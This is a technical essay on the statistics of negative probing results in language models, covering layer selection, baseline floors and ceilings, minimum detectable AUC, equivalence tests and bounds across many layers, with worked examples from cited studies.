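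The remedy is to choose the layer on one set of examples and score it on another. Garg divided the Othello games into three parts, with 60% for training the probes, 20% for choosing the layer and 20% for a single final test. Garg chose layer 5 for the colour labels and layer 6 for the mine, yours and empty labels. Garg kept all positions from a game in the same part, so no game in the final test had been used for training or for choosing the layer.

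Picking the highest-scoring layer makes a negative claim harder to support, so if even the best of 32 layers does not beat the comparison score, a lucky pick cannot explain the null. A weak signal can still be missed, however, because noise in a small selection set may lead the researcher to run the final test at a layer where the signal is faint. Papers that make negative claims should therefore publish the score and interval for every layer, as well as the final test score of the chosen one.

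A researcher can also choose the layer using a property other than the one being tested. Subhnil and colleagues chose layers 23 and 24 because probes there best predicted whether the final answer was correct, without looking at the type or location of the failure. This kept the choice of layer from biasing their later tests, but the best layers for predicting correctness may not be the best for locating a mistake. They also compared activations at layers 8 to 36 using a distance measure that required no training. It stayed close to chance at every layer they tested, but they used only 76 attempts, and the measure is much cruder than a trained probe.

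### Which probes, and how much training they had

"We trained a linear probe" leaves out choices that affect the score, including regularisation. This is usually a penalty on large weights, which discourages the probe from fitting chance patterns in the training data. Each GPT-2 Small activation has 768 numbers, so with 300 training examples a linear probe can usually fit any set of labels perfectly, including random ones.

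The record should list every regularization penalty tried and the data used to choose among them, because a null result obtained with only one penalty may reflect overfitting. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* used a common default penalty, and its probes had a training AUC of about 1 at every sample size. In the fitted trends, a tenfold increase in data reduced the gap between training and test scores by only 13–24% with that penalty, but by about half with one 100 times as strong.

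The other choice is the training budget, meaning the number of examples and how long the probe trains on them. Two studies of the same Othello network show its effect. The nonlinear colour probes of Li and colleagues classified 98.3% of squares correctly. Garg trained similar probes on fewer examples, about 4,700 positions per square, and they scored 89.2%, so Garg treats the newer figures as lower bounds. The drop was much smaller for linear probes that label squares as mine, yours or empty. Garg's scored 98.6%, compared with the 99.6% that Nanda and colleagues obtained with a training set of 3.5 million games.

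With very little data, nonlinear probes can do worse than linear ones. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* compared them in 72 settings, covering every combination of six models, four demographic properties and three proportions of sentences containing a demographic term. Each setting used 300 sentences.

| Probe | Median AUC difference from the linear probe | Settings where it gained more than 0.005 | Settings where it detected the property |
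|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | – | – | 69 of 72 |
| One-hidden-layer network | −0.015 | 4 of 72 | 53 of 72 |
| Kernel probe | −0.068 | 0 of 72 | 46 of 72 |

A flexible probe can fit many more boundaries than a linear one, and with 300 examples, many of them fit the training data equally well. Most of these boundaries reflect chance patterns in the sample and do badly on new texts. The extra flexibility helps only if the property has a form that a linear probe cannot decode, as colour does in Othello. The demographic terms seem to have been close to linearly decodable already, so there was little to gain. The largest improvement was 0.035 AUC, for religion, with the small network on BERT-base.

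These losses are not evidence about what the activations contain. A one-hidden-layer network with standard rectified units, which output max(0, *z*), can reproduce any linear probe, because *w* · *h* = max(0, *w* · *h*) − max(0, −*w* · *h*). If such a network scores below a linear probe on new texts, training failed to find weights that would have scored better. So when both probes fail on 300 examples, the network's failure adds little evidence to the linear probe's. It would add more if the researchers also showed that the network's score had levelled off as the training set grew.

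### A search table

All of this fits in a table with one row for every combination the researchers tried, including failures and abandoned early attempts. Subhnil and colleagues publish something close to this. For each probe, they list the labels, the training examples, the steps it could use and the model sizes they tested. For their main probe, they also list the number of layers, the learning rate, the batch size and the stopping rule.

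The row below describes one run from *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, in which a linear probe predicted gender.

| Model | Labels | Texts and split | Layer | Position | Probe and training | How the layer was chosen | Test score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, 124 million parameters | Male or female term; random label if the sentence has neither | 300 sentences, 30% with a gender term; five-fold grouped split, five seeds | 6 of 12 | Average over all tokens | Logistic regression on standardised activations; squared-weight penalty, *C* = 1 | Fixed rule: the middle layer | AUC 0.699 |

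The row shows the gaps in this run, which covered only one layer and one penalty and included no single-token readings. The paper's layer scan and nonlinear probes would go in further rows. If no row in the finished table included a single-token reading, the table would not support a negative claim about individual tokens.

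## Choosing the score that counts as a null

Belinkov asks whether a probe accuracy of 87.8 is high or low, which we can't tell without another score to compare it with. Chance is the most familiar comparison score and usually the easiest to beat.

*From Encoding to Generation* (2026) shows that reasonable comparisons can produce very different scores. It trained probes to sort written descriptions into ten emotions and scored several alternatives on the same test set.

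| Source of the score | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 10.0% |
| The probe, trained on shuffled labels | 10.6% |
| The probe, reading token embeddings from before the first layer | 54.5% |
| A classifier given word frequencies and no activations | 54.6% |
| The best probe, at layer 11 | 63.6% |

A probe that scored 54% here would beat guessing by 44 points but do no better than the word-frequency classifier. Even the best probe beats that classifier by only 9 points.

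### Guessing and shuffled labels

The score a probe would get by guessing depends on the metric. It is 0.5 for AUC and the share of examples in the most common class for accuracy. For AUPRC, which summarises how precise a probe stays as it flags more examples, it is the share of examples that are positive. *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (2026), which probes for the kinds of reasoning step a model takes, lists a chance AUPRC of 0.143 for seven kinds of step and 0.200 for five.

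A probe trained on shuffled labels should score about the same as guessing. If it scores clearly higher, information is leaking between the training and test data. A complete shuffle destroys trivial patterns that the real probe could exploit, so the resulting score can be too low to use as the null.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether patching an activation (copying it into another run of the model) will succeed. Patches from early in the chain of reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. To account for this, the researchers shuffled the control probes' labels only among activations at the same position, so the controls could still learn the position pattern. The real probes' AUC was higher than the controls' by an average of 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen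 2.5 7B.

### An untrained network

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a 2009 experiment in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. Standard analyses found brain regions that predicted the photographs' emotional content. The paper tested a neural network version by running 300 film-review sentences through a BERT model with random weights. A simple probe on the activations predicted the reviews' sentiment better than chance.

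A probe can learn that "awful" goes with bad reviews even from a network with random weights, because those weights scramble a given word's vector in much the same way each time. To find out what training added, researchers can run the same probe on a randomly initialised copy of the network. The paper reports that this comparison removed some false discoveries and made many of the remaining effects much smaller. It also suggests narrower versions, such as randomising a single block or using a partly trained checkpoint.

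Using an untrained network as the baseline can also produce a false null. Hewitt and Liang put an untrained network on top of ELMo's word vectors and trained probes with one hidden layer to predict parts of speech. The probes reached 97.1% accuracy on the untrained network and 97.0% on ELMo's second trained layer, so accuracy alone would suggest that the trained layer had learned nothing about parts of speech.

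### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang's control task, which assigns each word a random label, helps explain this tie. Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. On ELMo's first layer, their linear probe has a selectivity of 26.0 points (97.2 − 71.2), while their one-hidden-layer network has 4.5 (97.3 − 92.8).

In the tied comparison, selectivity was 1.6 points on the untrained network and 8.8 on ELMo's second layer, so the control accuracies were 95.5% and 88.2%, respectively. The probe tagged parts of speech almost equally well on both, even though word identity was harder to read from the ELMo layer. Hewitt and Liang infer that the probe must have relied on something that layer had learned from context.

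A result can have selectivity near zero without being null. When the same kind of probe predicted which word each word depends on grammatically, it scored 92.3% on the real task and 93.0% on the control, a selectivity of −0.7. The probe was clearly decoding a lot of grammar. Its selectivity was low because the control task was easy, since each word followed one of only three rules, such as "attach to the first word".

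Pimentel and colleagues object that control tasks don't resemble language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but a control task always gives it the same label, so the best strategy is simply to memorise each word's label. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that its prompt-based probe scored 74.48% on random tags, which made it the least selective method in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper questions selectivity's assumption that a representation cannot itself help a probe learn random labels. Belinkov adds that it is unclear how to build control tasks for properties of whole sentences.

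### What the text gives away

For sentence-level properties, a text-only classifier is often the more useful floor. It is usually logistic regression on TF-IDF features, which count each word in a text and give rarer words more weight. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) trains text classifiers separately on single words, words plus adjacent pairs, short character sequences, and text length, using the probe's data splits, and takes the best score as the floor. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) counts a probe as evidence of internal information only if it beats both the majority class and a text classifier.

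This floor can be very high. In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), TF-IDF classifiers detected sycophantic responses with AUCs of 0.84 to 0.97. Activation probes scored 0.03 to 0.08 higher for Llama-3.1-8B and only 0.01 to 0.03 higher for Gemma-3-12B. The result can also vary within one study. In *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought*, probes beat the text classifier overall, but the text classifier did slightly better on steps that break a problem into parts, because those steps contain stock phrases.

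The classifier should receive all the text the model has processed by the probed token. *Why2Speak* (2026) found that probes applied before the model reasoned only modestly outperformed a classifier trained on the prompt, while probes applied afterwards outperformed it by much more. This suggests that information about the decision emerged during the reasoning. Showing that the activations held more information than the written reasoning would require giving the classifier that reasoning too.

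*Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) makes the fullest use of the text floor. It is about benchmark contamination, when a model's training data includes test questions. Researchers look for contamination by training a probe to separate suspect texts from texts the model has not seen, but the probe will use any difference between the two sets.

Braun's floor is a classifier that combines averaged token embeddings, character sequences, simple counts such as length and share of digits, and the text's likelihood under a separate model. On WikiMIA, a popular test set that separates older Wikipedia text from newer text, it reached a balanced accuracy of about 0.86 without using the audited model, so Braun's protocol gives no verdict on that test set. On training and validation texts from the Pile, a public training corpus, the classifier scored between 0.490 and 0.521, which is close to chance.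 A probe's success there could therefore have been evidence about the audited model, but all four Pile tests were null.

Adding control features can weaken the floor. In Braun's simulations, increasing their number from 96 to 1,200 lowered the classifier's accuracy from 0.652 to 0.570, because the same amount of data had to fit more weights. The probe's lead over the floor grew even though the model had not changed, and false detections became common. For negative claims, the risk is a floor that is too high because it contains the signal itself. If Braun's separate model had also trained on the test questions, its likelihoods would help to identify them, which would raise the floor and could hide real memorisation. Braun prefers this error because it avoids false alarms, but it makes false nulls more likely.

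### When the probe and the text tie

Suppose a probe and a text-only classifier both reach 0.70 accuracy on two equally common classes. The probe is well above chance, but it may only be recovering the words that the classifier uses. Its score is therefore a null result, because it gives no evidence that the learned representation encodes anything beyond the wording.

A tie between the probe and the text classifier doesn't show that the model lacks the property, either. Suppose a telltale word reveals the label in 40% of the texts, context reveals it in another 40%, and nothing reveals it in the remaining 20%. The text classifier gets the first group right and guesses correctly on half of the rest, for 40% + 30% = 70%. If the activations carry only the contextual information, the probe also scores 40% + 30% = 70%, but on different texts. A classifier given both inputs would score 80% + 10%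 = 90%.

Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, turn this into a method. They train one probe on the baseline features *B* joined to the activation *h*, and another on *B* joined to a vector of zeros. The result is the difference

Perf([*B*; *h*]) − Perf([*B*; 0]).

In the example, this is 20 points, while subtracting the text classifier's score from the probe's gives zero. If performance is measured as negative log loss, the difference estimates the usable information that *h* adds to *B*, which is *H*ᵥ(*Y* | *B*) − *H*ᵥ(*Y* | *B*, *h*).

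With ELMo's word vectors as the baseline, plain subtraction showed part-of-speech information falling from 0.20 bits at the first contextual layer to 0.16 at the second. Conditional probing gave 0.22 and 0.20. Much of the apparent decline came from the second layer losing information that the word vectors already supplied. In RoBERTa, part-of-speech information missing from the word vectors also lasted into deeper layers than plain subtraction had suggested. Conditioning did not change the results for sentiment or named entities.

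### Ceilings and headroom

A probe can also look bad because errors in the test labels limit how high any probe can score. Suppose random errors flip 20% of the labels in a two-class test set. A perfect probe would then score only 80%. A probe that is right 90% of the time would score 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74%, and a text classifier that is right 70% of the time would score 62%. The label errors shrink the probe's lead from 20 points to 12, which is easy to miss in a small study.

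Researchers can estimate the ceiling from human performance or from a dedicated model trained on the full input. If label noise sets the limit, they can label some examples twice. With two classes and independent errors at rate *e*, the two labels for an example differ with probability 2*e*(1 − *e*), so a disagreement rate of 32% implies an error rate of 20%.

Garg combines the floor and ceiling into one number. The researcher first declares a target *T*, a restricted set of information *O* (such as the spelling of a place name), and the full input *I*. For numerical targets, the score is *R*², the share of the target's variance that a predictor explains. The floor is the best *R*² that any predictor could achieve from *O*, which is 1 − E[Var(*T* | *O*)]/Var(*T*), and the ceiling is the same quantity for *I*. The gap between them is the headroom, and the normalised score is

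*U* = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

*U* is 0 for a probe at the floor and 1 for a probe at the ceiling. For classification, *U* uses accuracy instead of *R*². In the noisy-label example, *U* is (74 − 62)/(80 − 62) = 0.67, the same as the clean-label value of (90 − 70)/(100 − 70) = 0.67. With the ceiling left at 100%, the noisy-label value would be 0.32.

Garg tested the method on small transformers that estimate an overall effect from 32 simulated studies. The studies' true effects vary by a hidden amount, which the network has to infer to weight the studies properly. Garg probed for the studies' total precision, which depends on that amount. When the studies became noisier, the probe's *R*² fell from 0.64 to 0.40. The exact ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, while the floor rose only from 0.01 to 0.09, so the normalised score went from 0.78 to 0.82. The raw score fell because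 the data had become less informative, and the network was still recovering about the same share of the information that remained.

Conditional probing alone would have been misleading here, because its gain fell from 0.58 to 0.31. Divided by the headroom, it stayed at 0.95.

Garg also computed text-only floors for published probes on Llama-2 models. The ceilings are unknown, so Garg set them to 1. The scores below are *R*² for place probes and accuracies for the others.

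| Target and model | Text-only floor | Published probe | *U* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinates of places worldwide, 70B | 0.61 | 0.91 | 0.77 |
| Coordinates of New York City places, 70B | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| Coordinates of New York City places, 7B | 0.33 | 0.22 | −0.17 |
| Truth of translations, after training on number comparisons, 70B | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| Age of the user, 13B chat | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.11 |
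| Education of the user, 13B chat | 0.97 | 0.96 | −0.24 |

The worldwide and translation results hold up well. Wording learned from number comparisons doesn't help in judging translations, so the probe's 0.97 must come from something else. The New York names often contain boroughs and numbers, and the larger model's score lies inside the floor's 95% interval of 0.29 to 0.37.

User attributes leave almost no headroom, so tiny differences in accuracy produce large changes in *U*. The conversations were role-plays written to reveal each attribute, and Garg concludes that the results can neither establish nor rule out an internal model of the user. Testing for one would require conversations whose wording does not reveal the attribute.

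*U* can understate what the activations add in two ways, which matters when the claim is negative. First, setting an unknown ceiling to 1 lowers any positive score. This is cautious when claiming success, but it makes a weak result look closer to a null. Second, *U* is lower when the activation loses information that was already in *O*. In the tied example, *U* is 0 even though the activation supplies everything the telltale words lack. Garg's conditional version replaces the probe's score with the score from *O* and the activation together, which gives 1 in the same example. It is the better basis for claiming that the activations add nothing.

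### What to print beside a null score

Garg recommends choosing *O*, *I* and *T* before looking at any probe scores and, where several floors are defensible, reporting a series of increasingly rich ones. A null score then needs these numbers beside it, each with an interval:

| Score | Details to give with it |
|---|---|
| Guessing | The metric and the share of each class |
| Shuffled or control labels | What the shuffle held fixed, such as position; for a control task, both accuracies as well as the selectivity |
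| Untrained network | Which parts had random weights, and how many random copies the researchers tried |
| Best text-only classifier | Every feature set tried, and confirmation that the splits and available text matched the probe's |
| Text features and activation together | The gain over the text features alone |
| Ceiling | How the researchers estimated it, or "unknown" |

For the smaller model's New York result, the entry would list the probe's *R*² of 0.22, a guessing score of 0, a spelling floor of 0.33 and an unknown ceiling. Those numbers are enough to report that the probe gave no evidence of a city map beyond the place names, but claiming that the activations add nothing to the names would also require the joint score.

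## Sample sizes, intervals and the weakest signal a study could have found

Suppose an auditor tests a probe for a hidden trait on 100 examples, 50 with the trait and 50 without, and gets an AUC of 0.52. A significance test gives a p-value of about 0.37, meaning that random guessing would score 0.52 or more in about 37% of such studies. The p-value is above the conventional significance threshold of 0.05, so the auditor has not found the trait, but claiming that it is absent takes a different calculation.

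### Why p above 0.05 does not show absence

On 100 balanced test examples, an AUC has to reach about 0.595 to be significant. If a probe's true AUC (the score it would get on unlimited test examples) is 0.60, its measured AUC would still fall below 0.595 by chance in about 47% of studies. If the true AUC is 0.55, this would happen in about 78% of studies.

Halsey (2025) explains to biologists in *Saying ‘no’ with confidence* that a p-value can be evidence against the hypothesis of no effect but never for it. Yet according to *Why and how we should join the shift from significance testing*, around half of published papers across several research fields conclude that there was no effect because p was above 0.05.

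*Not all generalisation failures can be bought back* (Zhang and Yao, 2026) shows how often small samples miss a real effect. In recordings of 75 people hearing tones, the brain's well-established response to a tone was clear in the group average (p = 0.0002). When Zhang and Yao tested each person separately on 30 tones, scalp recordings gave significant results for only 53% of listeners, and heart rate for 23%. With 240 tones per person, scalp recordings gave significant results for 72 of the 75.

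### The minimum detectable effect

If a probe's scores have nothing to do with the labels, every ordering of the test examples is equally likely. The AUC then varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of

σ₀ = √[(*n*₊ + *n*₋ + 1) / (12 *n*₊ *n*₋)],

where *n*₊ and *n*₋ are the numbers of positive and negative test examples. The formula is exact for a fixed probe and a separate test set, as long as no two scores tie.

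In a one-sided test at the 5% level, an AUC is significant if it exceeds 0.5 + 1.645σ₀. For 80% of studies to exceed that cutoff, the true AUC must be 0.842σ₀ above it. The minimum detectable AUC is therefore about 0.5 + 2.49σ₀. This uses σ₀ for the spread under a real signal too, which is close enough for AUCs near 0.5. With 50 examples of each class, σ₀ is √(101/30,000) = 0.058, so the minimum detectable AUC is 0.5 + 2.49 × 0.058 = 0.644.

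| Positive + negative test examples | σ₀ | Lowest significant AUC | Minimum detectable AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 + 50 | 0.058 | 0.595 | 0.644 |
| 150 + 150 | 0.033 | 0.555 | 0.583 |
| 500 + 500 | 0.018 | 0.530 | 0.545 |
| 2,500 + 2,500 | 0.008 | 0.513 | 0.520 |
| 20 + 980 | 0.065 | 0.607 | 0.662 |

Halving the minimum detectable effect takes four times as many examples. Class balance also matters when a trait is rare. A test set of 1,000 examples with only 20 positives is worse for detecting a weak signal than a balanced set of 100, so a paper that reports only the total can make a weak study look strong.

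The minimum detectable effect describes a study's design and is easy to misread once the results are in. *MOSAIC* (2026), a benchmark for conversational agents, notes that it does not mean the experiment rules out all larger effects. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) reports both the minimum detectable effect and the smallest effect the data ruled out, in standard deviations. In one comparison, the minimum detectable effect was 0.22, but the data ruled out only effects of 0.34 or more because the observed difference was 0.21. In another, the minimum detectable effect was 0.59, but the data ruled out effects of 0.43 or more.

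Confusing the minimum detectable effect with the interval can also make a null look weaker than it is. *Outcome Monitors* (2026), which studies how AI agents recover from failed tools, reports several null controls and warns that none of them can count as evidence of equivalence, because the minimum detectable effects were 17 to 23 percentage points. But one of those controls had a 95% interval of −5.3 to 5.3 points, which corresponds to a minimum detectable effect of about 7.5 points, not the 17 in the table. Researchers should use the minimum detectable effect to plan a study and the interval to describe what it found.

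### When only some texts carry the signal

The signal strength to expect from a probe depends heavily on the texts. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, by Mo Hai and Haifeng Li, opens with an auditor who probes the same language model for gender on three sets of texts. A linear probe scores an AUC of 1.0 on pairs such as "He is a doctor" and "She is a doctor". It scores 0.70 on a corpus where about seven in ten sentences mention no demographic attribute, and 0.55, which is indistinguishable from guessing, on a sample of 100 sentences with even fewer gendered words.

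Hai and Li derive a law that links these scores. In their setup, a share α of the texts carries the signal. The activations of those texts form two bell-shaped clusters, one per class, with centres *s* standard deviations apart. The other texts are neutral, so their activations lie around the midpoint between the two centres and their labels are random.

In a random pair of one positive and one negative example, both carry the signal with probability α², and the best possible probe then ranks them correctly with probability Φ(*s*/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Exactly one carries it with probability 2α(1 − α). The gap between the two is then half as wide, and the probability of a correct ranking is Φ(*s*/(2√2)). If neither carries it, the probe can only guess. Adding these up gives

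AUC(α) = α² Φ(*s*/√2) + 2α(1 − α) Φ(*s*/(2√2)) + (1 − α)²/2.

If the clusters are far apart, both Φ terms are close to 1 and the law reduces to 1 − (1 − α)²/2. The best possible AUC is then 0.755 at α = 0.3 and 0.549 at α = 0.05, even though the probe detects the signal perfectly wherever it occurs. No probe can exceed this limit in this setup, so a more flexible probe will not help if the corpus has too little signal.

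Hai and Li then ask what share of texts must carry the signal for a test to detect it. The condition is that AUC(α) exceeds 0.5 by at least 2.49σ₀, again for 80% power. With well-separated clusters, this works out at about 16% of 100 balanced test texts, 9% of 300 or 5% of 1,000. For weaker signals the threshold is roughly

α* ≈ 2.05 × 2.49 / (*s*√*n*),

where *n* is the number of test texts. If the clusters are half as far apart, twice as many texts must carry the signal, or the test set must be four times as large.

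If the test size is below the threshold, a null result could mean either that the model lacks the signal or that the test was too small to find it. Hai and Li advise auditors to report such results as "underpowered" instead of "unbiased". Before probing, the auditor should measure the share of texts that carry the signal, choose the smallest separation that would matter, and compute the test size needed to detect it. If the corpus is too small, the auditor can collect more texts or add ones that carry the signal.

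They tested the theory on BERT-base, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and four sizes of GPT-2, using the same four demographic traits as in their layer scans. When every sentence contained a demographic term, all 24 combinations of model and trait had an AUC of 1.000. That score is a poor measure of how strongly a model separates the groups, because any *s* above about 4 produces it, and the measured separations ranged from 8 to 40. When 30% of 300 sentences contained a term, the AUCs fell to between 0.67 and 0.73. All were significant and 0.03 to 0.08 below the predicted maximum.

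For each combination, Hai and Li also measured *s* once, on sentences that all contained a term, and used it to predict the AUC at nine different shares. The average error was 0.015 for the median combination and 0.048 for the worst. The agreement is good, but the test is less demanding than it sounds, because with separations this large the predicted curve hardly depends on *s*. The experiment therefore mostly confirms the effect of diluting a strong signal. It provides less evidence about faint signals, which are the usual concern with a null result.

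The theory also assumes the best possible probe, but a real probe has to learn its weights from the data. On synthetic data with a known signal, the share at which real probes succeeded half the time was 2 to 2.5 times the theoretical threshold. Because the threshold is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, closing a gap like that would take roughly four to six times as many texts. The computed test size is therefore a minimum, and an auditor who uses exactly that many texts may still miss the signal.

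Other assumptions matter when applying the formula elsewhere:

- **Neutral texts carry no information about the label.** This held in the experiments because Hai and Li gave neutral sentences random labels. When they instead drew those labels from occupational stereotypes with probability 0.75, the AUC levelled off at 0.64 to 0.69 as demographic terms became rare, instead of falling towards 0.5.
- **Neutral activations lie midway between the clusters.** This was roughly true in 22 of the 24 combinations.
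- **The clusters are Gaussian with the same spread.** If they lie on a curved surface, a linear probe sees only the straight-line distance between them, which lowers the best linear score. Hai and Li worked this out for spheres but treated it only as a qualitative correction for language models.
- **The test texts resemble the real ones.** The main experiments used English templates and one pair of groups per trait. Paraphrasing the templates cut the measured separation by about half or more.

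### Repeated splits and related examples

Researchers with little data often use cross-validation. They divide the examples into, say, five parts, train on four, test on the fifth, and rotate until every example has a test score. Many then repeat this with several random seeds and average the results, but every run uses the same texts, so the runs are not independent measurements. If the scores from different seeds have a correlation of 0.9, averaging five of them reduces the standard deviation by only 4%, whereas averaging five independent studies would reduce it by 55%.

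Hai and Li ran their whole pipeline on random noise, where every detection is false, to measure how much this matters. A test at the 5% level should have produced false detections 5% of the time.

| Standard deviation the test assumed | False detections |
|---|---|
| σ₀/√5, treating five seeds as independent | 22–32% |
| σ₀ | 7–11% |
| 1.4σ₀ | 2–4% |

The false-detection rate for σ₀/√5 reached 37% in a deliberately broken run, which drew 1,000 sentences from a pool of 680 and so contained duplicates. Plain σ₀ was also too small, because cross-validation scores each example with a probe trained on other examples' labels, so the scores aren't independent. The true spread was 1.17 to 1.31 times σ₀ in the sound runs, and Hai and Li chose 1.4 to leave a margin. Even with that correction, the broken run gave 12% false detections, which was still too many.

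This error can produce false discoveries, which is the usual worry, but it also makes null results look more precise than they are. Suppose a cross-validated probe scores an AUC of 0.50 on 300 balanced examples. If the researcher treats five seeds as independent, the one-sided 95% upper limit is 0.525, which seems to rule out all but a very weak signal. With a standard error of 1.4σ₀, the limit is 0.577. The factor of 1.4 is specific to this pipeline, so other studies should either run their own null control or use a single held-out test set, for which σ₀ needs no correction.

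Related examples cause a similar problem. Suppose a study has 1,000 activations, ten from each of 100 texts, and all ten share the text's label. If scores within a text have a correlation of 0.5, the average of all 1,000 scores is only as precise as the average of 1,000/(1 + 9 × 0.5) ≈ 182 independent scores. The AUC loses precision in roughly the same way, so the minimum detectable AUC rises from 0.545 to about 0.61.

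When a dataset contains ten activations from each of 100 texts, activations from the same text may not be independent. A grouped bootstrap gives an interval that accounts for this. The researcher draws 100 texts at random with replacement, takes all ten activations from each text drawn, and computes the AUC. After several thousand repetitions, the 5th and 95th percentiles of the AUCs form a 90% interval. The examples should be grouped by whatever they share, such as a source document, a template or a matched pair. If the researcher retrains the probe on every draw, all copies of a text must stay on the same side of the train-test split.

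Because the probe is held fixed, this interval covers only the uncertainty from the choice of test texts. Retraining a small network from different starting weights would change its score, as would training any probe on a different sample. Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, simulated comparisons between two training methods in which the AUC varied from run to run with a standard deviation of 0.01. The 95% intervals that resampled only the test items contained the true difference about 53% of the time. Adding runs did not help, because the intervals still left out the variation between runs.

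*A Controlled, Internally Audited Negative Result* (2026) studied deepfake detectors with three training runs per method. Its minimum detectable effect was 0.9 AUC points with videos as the unit of analysis and 1.5 with runs. For probing, the right unit depends on the claim. Many test texts may be enough for a claim about one trained model, but a claim about a training method needs several models trained with it.

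### Equivalence tests

An equivalence test reverses the usual burden of proof. The researcher first chooses the smallest effect of interest, δ, then tries to reject the hypothesis that the AUC differs from 0.5 by at least δ. The standard procedure, two one-sided tests (TOST), checks separately that the AUC is below 0.5 + δ and above 0.5 − δ, each at the 5% level. This is the same as checking that the whole 90% interval lies between those two values. The interval is 90%, not 95%, because each side has its own 5% error rate.

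Suppose the auditor with an AUC of 0.52 had decided beforehand that an AUC of 0.60 would matter. On 100 balanced test examples, the 90% interval is 0.425 to 0.615, so the test is inconclusive. On 1,000 examples, the same score has an interval of 0.490 to 0.550, and the test passes. On 10,000 examples, the interval would be 0.511 to 0.529, and the auditor would have found a real signal that is too weak to matter by their own standard.

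For most negative claims about probes, only the upper limit of the interval matters. However, an AUC far below 0.5 suggests an error and is not evidence that the signal is absent.

*Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) reports an example of each outcome. It examined whether a position effect distorts a test of sycophancy in language models. For free-form answers from the model Qwen3-4B, the effect was 0.7 percentage points on 196 items. The equivalence test passed at the preset margin of 4.5 points (p = 0.0415), and the paper calls this its one confirmed null. For multiple-choice answers from a compressed version of the same model, the effect was −7.8 points, and having fewer items widened the bound to 15.2 points either way. The paper lists that result as unresolved.

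A study can be so small that it has almost no chance of passing an equivalence test. Knopov and Shvai revisited a comparison of two ways to train an image model, with two training runs per method. The average AUCs differed by less than 0.006, but the equivalence test at a margin of 0.01 gave p = 0.33. They calculated that with so few runs, the test would have passed only about 3% of the time. An 80% chance of passing would take about 12 runs per method, even if the methods were identical. The failed test is therefore very weak evidence about whether the methods differed.

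The margin needs a justification, and a round number like an AUC of 0.60, which is 0.10 above chance, can be a poor choice. If only one text in twenty carries a signal, a probe that reads it perfectly has an AUC of at most 0.549 by Hai and Li's law. An auditor worried about such a signal needs a margin below 0.05, because passing at 0.10 would not rule it out. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026) based its margin on measured variation instead. To test whether small networks and linear probes perform equally well, it used twice the tolerance it had found for differences among the best three layers.

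Some researchers report the tightest margin that their data support, which Ferrara (2026) argues removes the researcher's choice of margin. In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara altered language models' activations and asked the models whether anything had changed. Over 11,216 pairs of altered and unaltered runs, the answers had an AUC of 0.5007, and the equivalence test bounded the advantage over guessing below 0.0015. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* takes a stricter view and calls such figures exclusion bounds rather than declarations of equivalence, because nobody decided in advance what size of effect would matter.

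The stricter wording is better in general, because any study can report some bound, however wide, but it makes little practical difference for a bound as small as Ferrara's. That bound is tight partly because the models gave yes-or-no answers, which produce many ties, and one model gave the same answer in every scorable trial. Distinct scores on the same number of independent examples would give a bound of about 0.007. The result also covers only what the models said. Linear probes on the activations of two of the models detected the alterations with 75% and 95.8% accuracy.

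### A bound for every layer

A scan of 32 layers gives 32 chances of a false positive, so researchers often apply the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% error rate by the number of tests.

Using this correction to support a null would be a mistake, because it raises the threshold for significance and makes signals easier to miss. With 100 balanced test examples and 32 layers, the minimum detectable AUC at each layer rises from 0.644 to about 0.72. A researcher could then report that "no layer was significant after correction" even if the model had a strong signal at several layers.

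To claim that every layer's AUC is below 0.60, the researcher should run the one-sided test against 0.60 at each layer, and every layer has to pass. This is called an intersection–union test, and it needs no correction for multiple comparisons. Suppose the claim is false because layer 12 has a true AUC of 0.60 or more. Layer 12 will pass its test at most 5% of the time, and requiring the other 31 layers to pass as well cannot make the false claim more likely. The two halves of TOST need no correction for the same reason, as Knopov and Shvai note. It also follows that the highest of the layers' one-sided 95% upper limits is a valid 95% upper limit for the best layer's AUC.

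Requiring every layer to pass takes a larger test set. Suppose the true AUC is 0.50 at every layer. With 300 balanced test examples, a single layer passes the test against 0.60 about 91% of the time. If the layers' errors were independent, all 32 would pass only about 5% of the time with 300 examples, but 99.8% of the time with 1,000. Neighbouring layers make similar errors, so in practice the chance of all 32 passing with 300 examples would be higher than 5%. If the claim also covers several positions or probe families, every combination has to pass.

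### Test examples and training examples

The calculations so far concern the test set, which determines how precisely a study measures a given probe. The training set determines how good that probe is. In *On the data requirements of probing*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022) write that larger training sets bring a probe closer to the best in its family, while larger test sets give more statistical power.

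An idealised example shows how far a trained probe's AUC can fall below that of the best linear probe. Suppose an activation has *d* = 4,096 numbers with independent noise, and the two classes are half a standard deviation apart (*s* = 0.5). The best linear probe has an AUC of 0.638. A simple linear probe uses the difference between the two classes' average activations as its weights. Trained on *n* balanced examples, it has an AUC of about Φ(*s*²/√(2(*s*² + 4*d*/*n*))), where 4*d*/*n* is the noise in the learned weights.

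| Training examples | True AUC of the trained probe |
|---|---|
| 200 | 0.508 |
| 2,000 | 0.524 |
| 20,000 | 0.568 |
| 200,000 | 0.621 |

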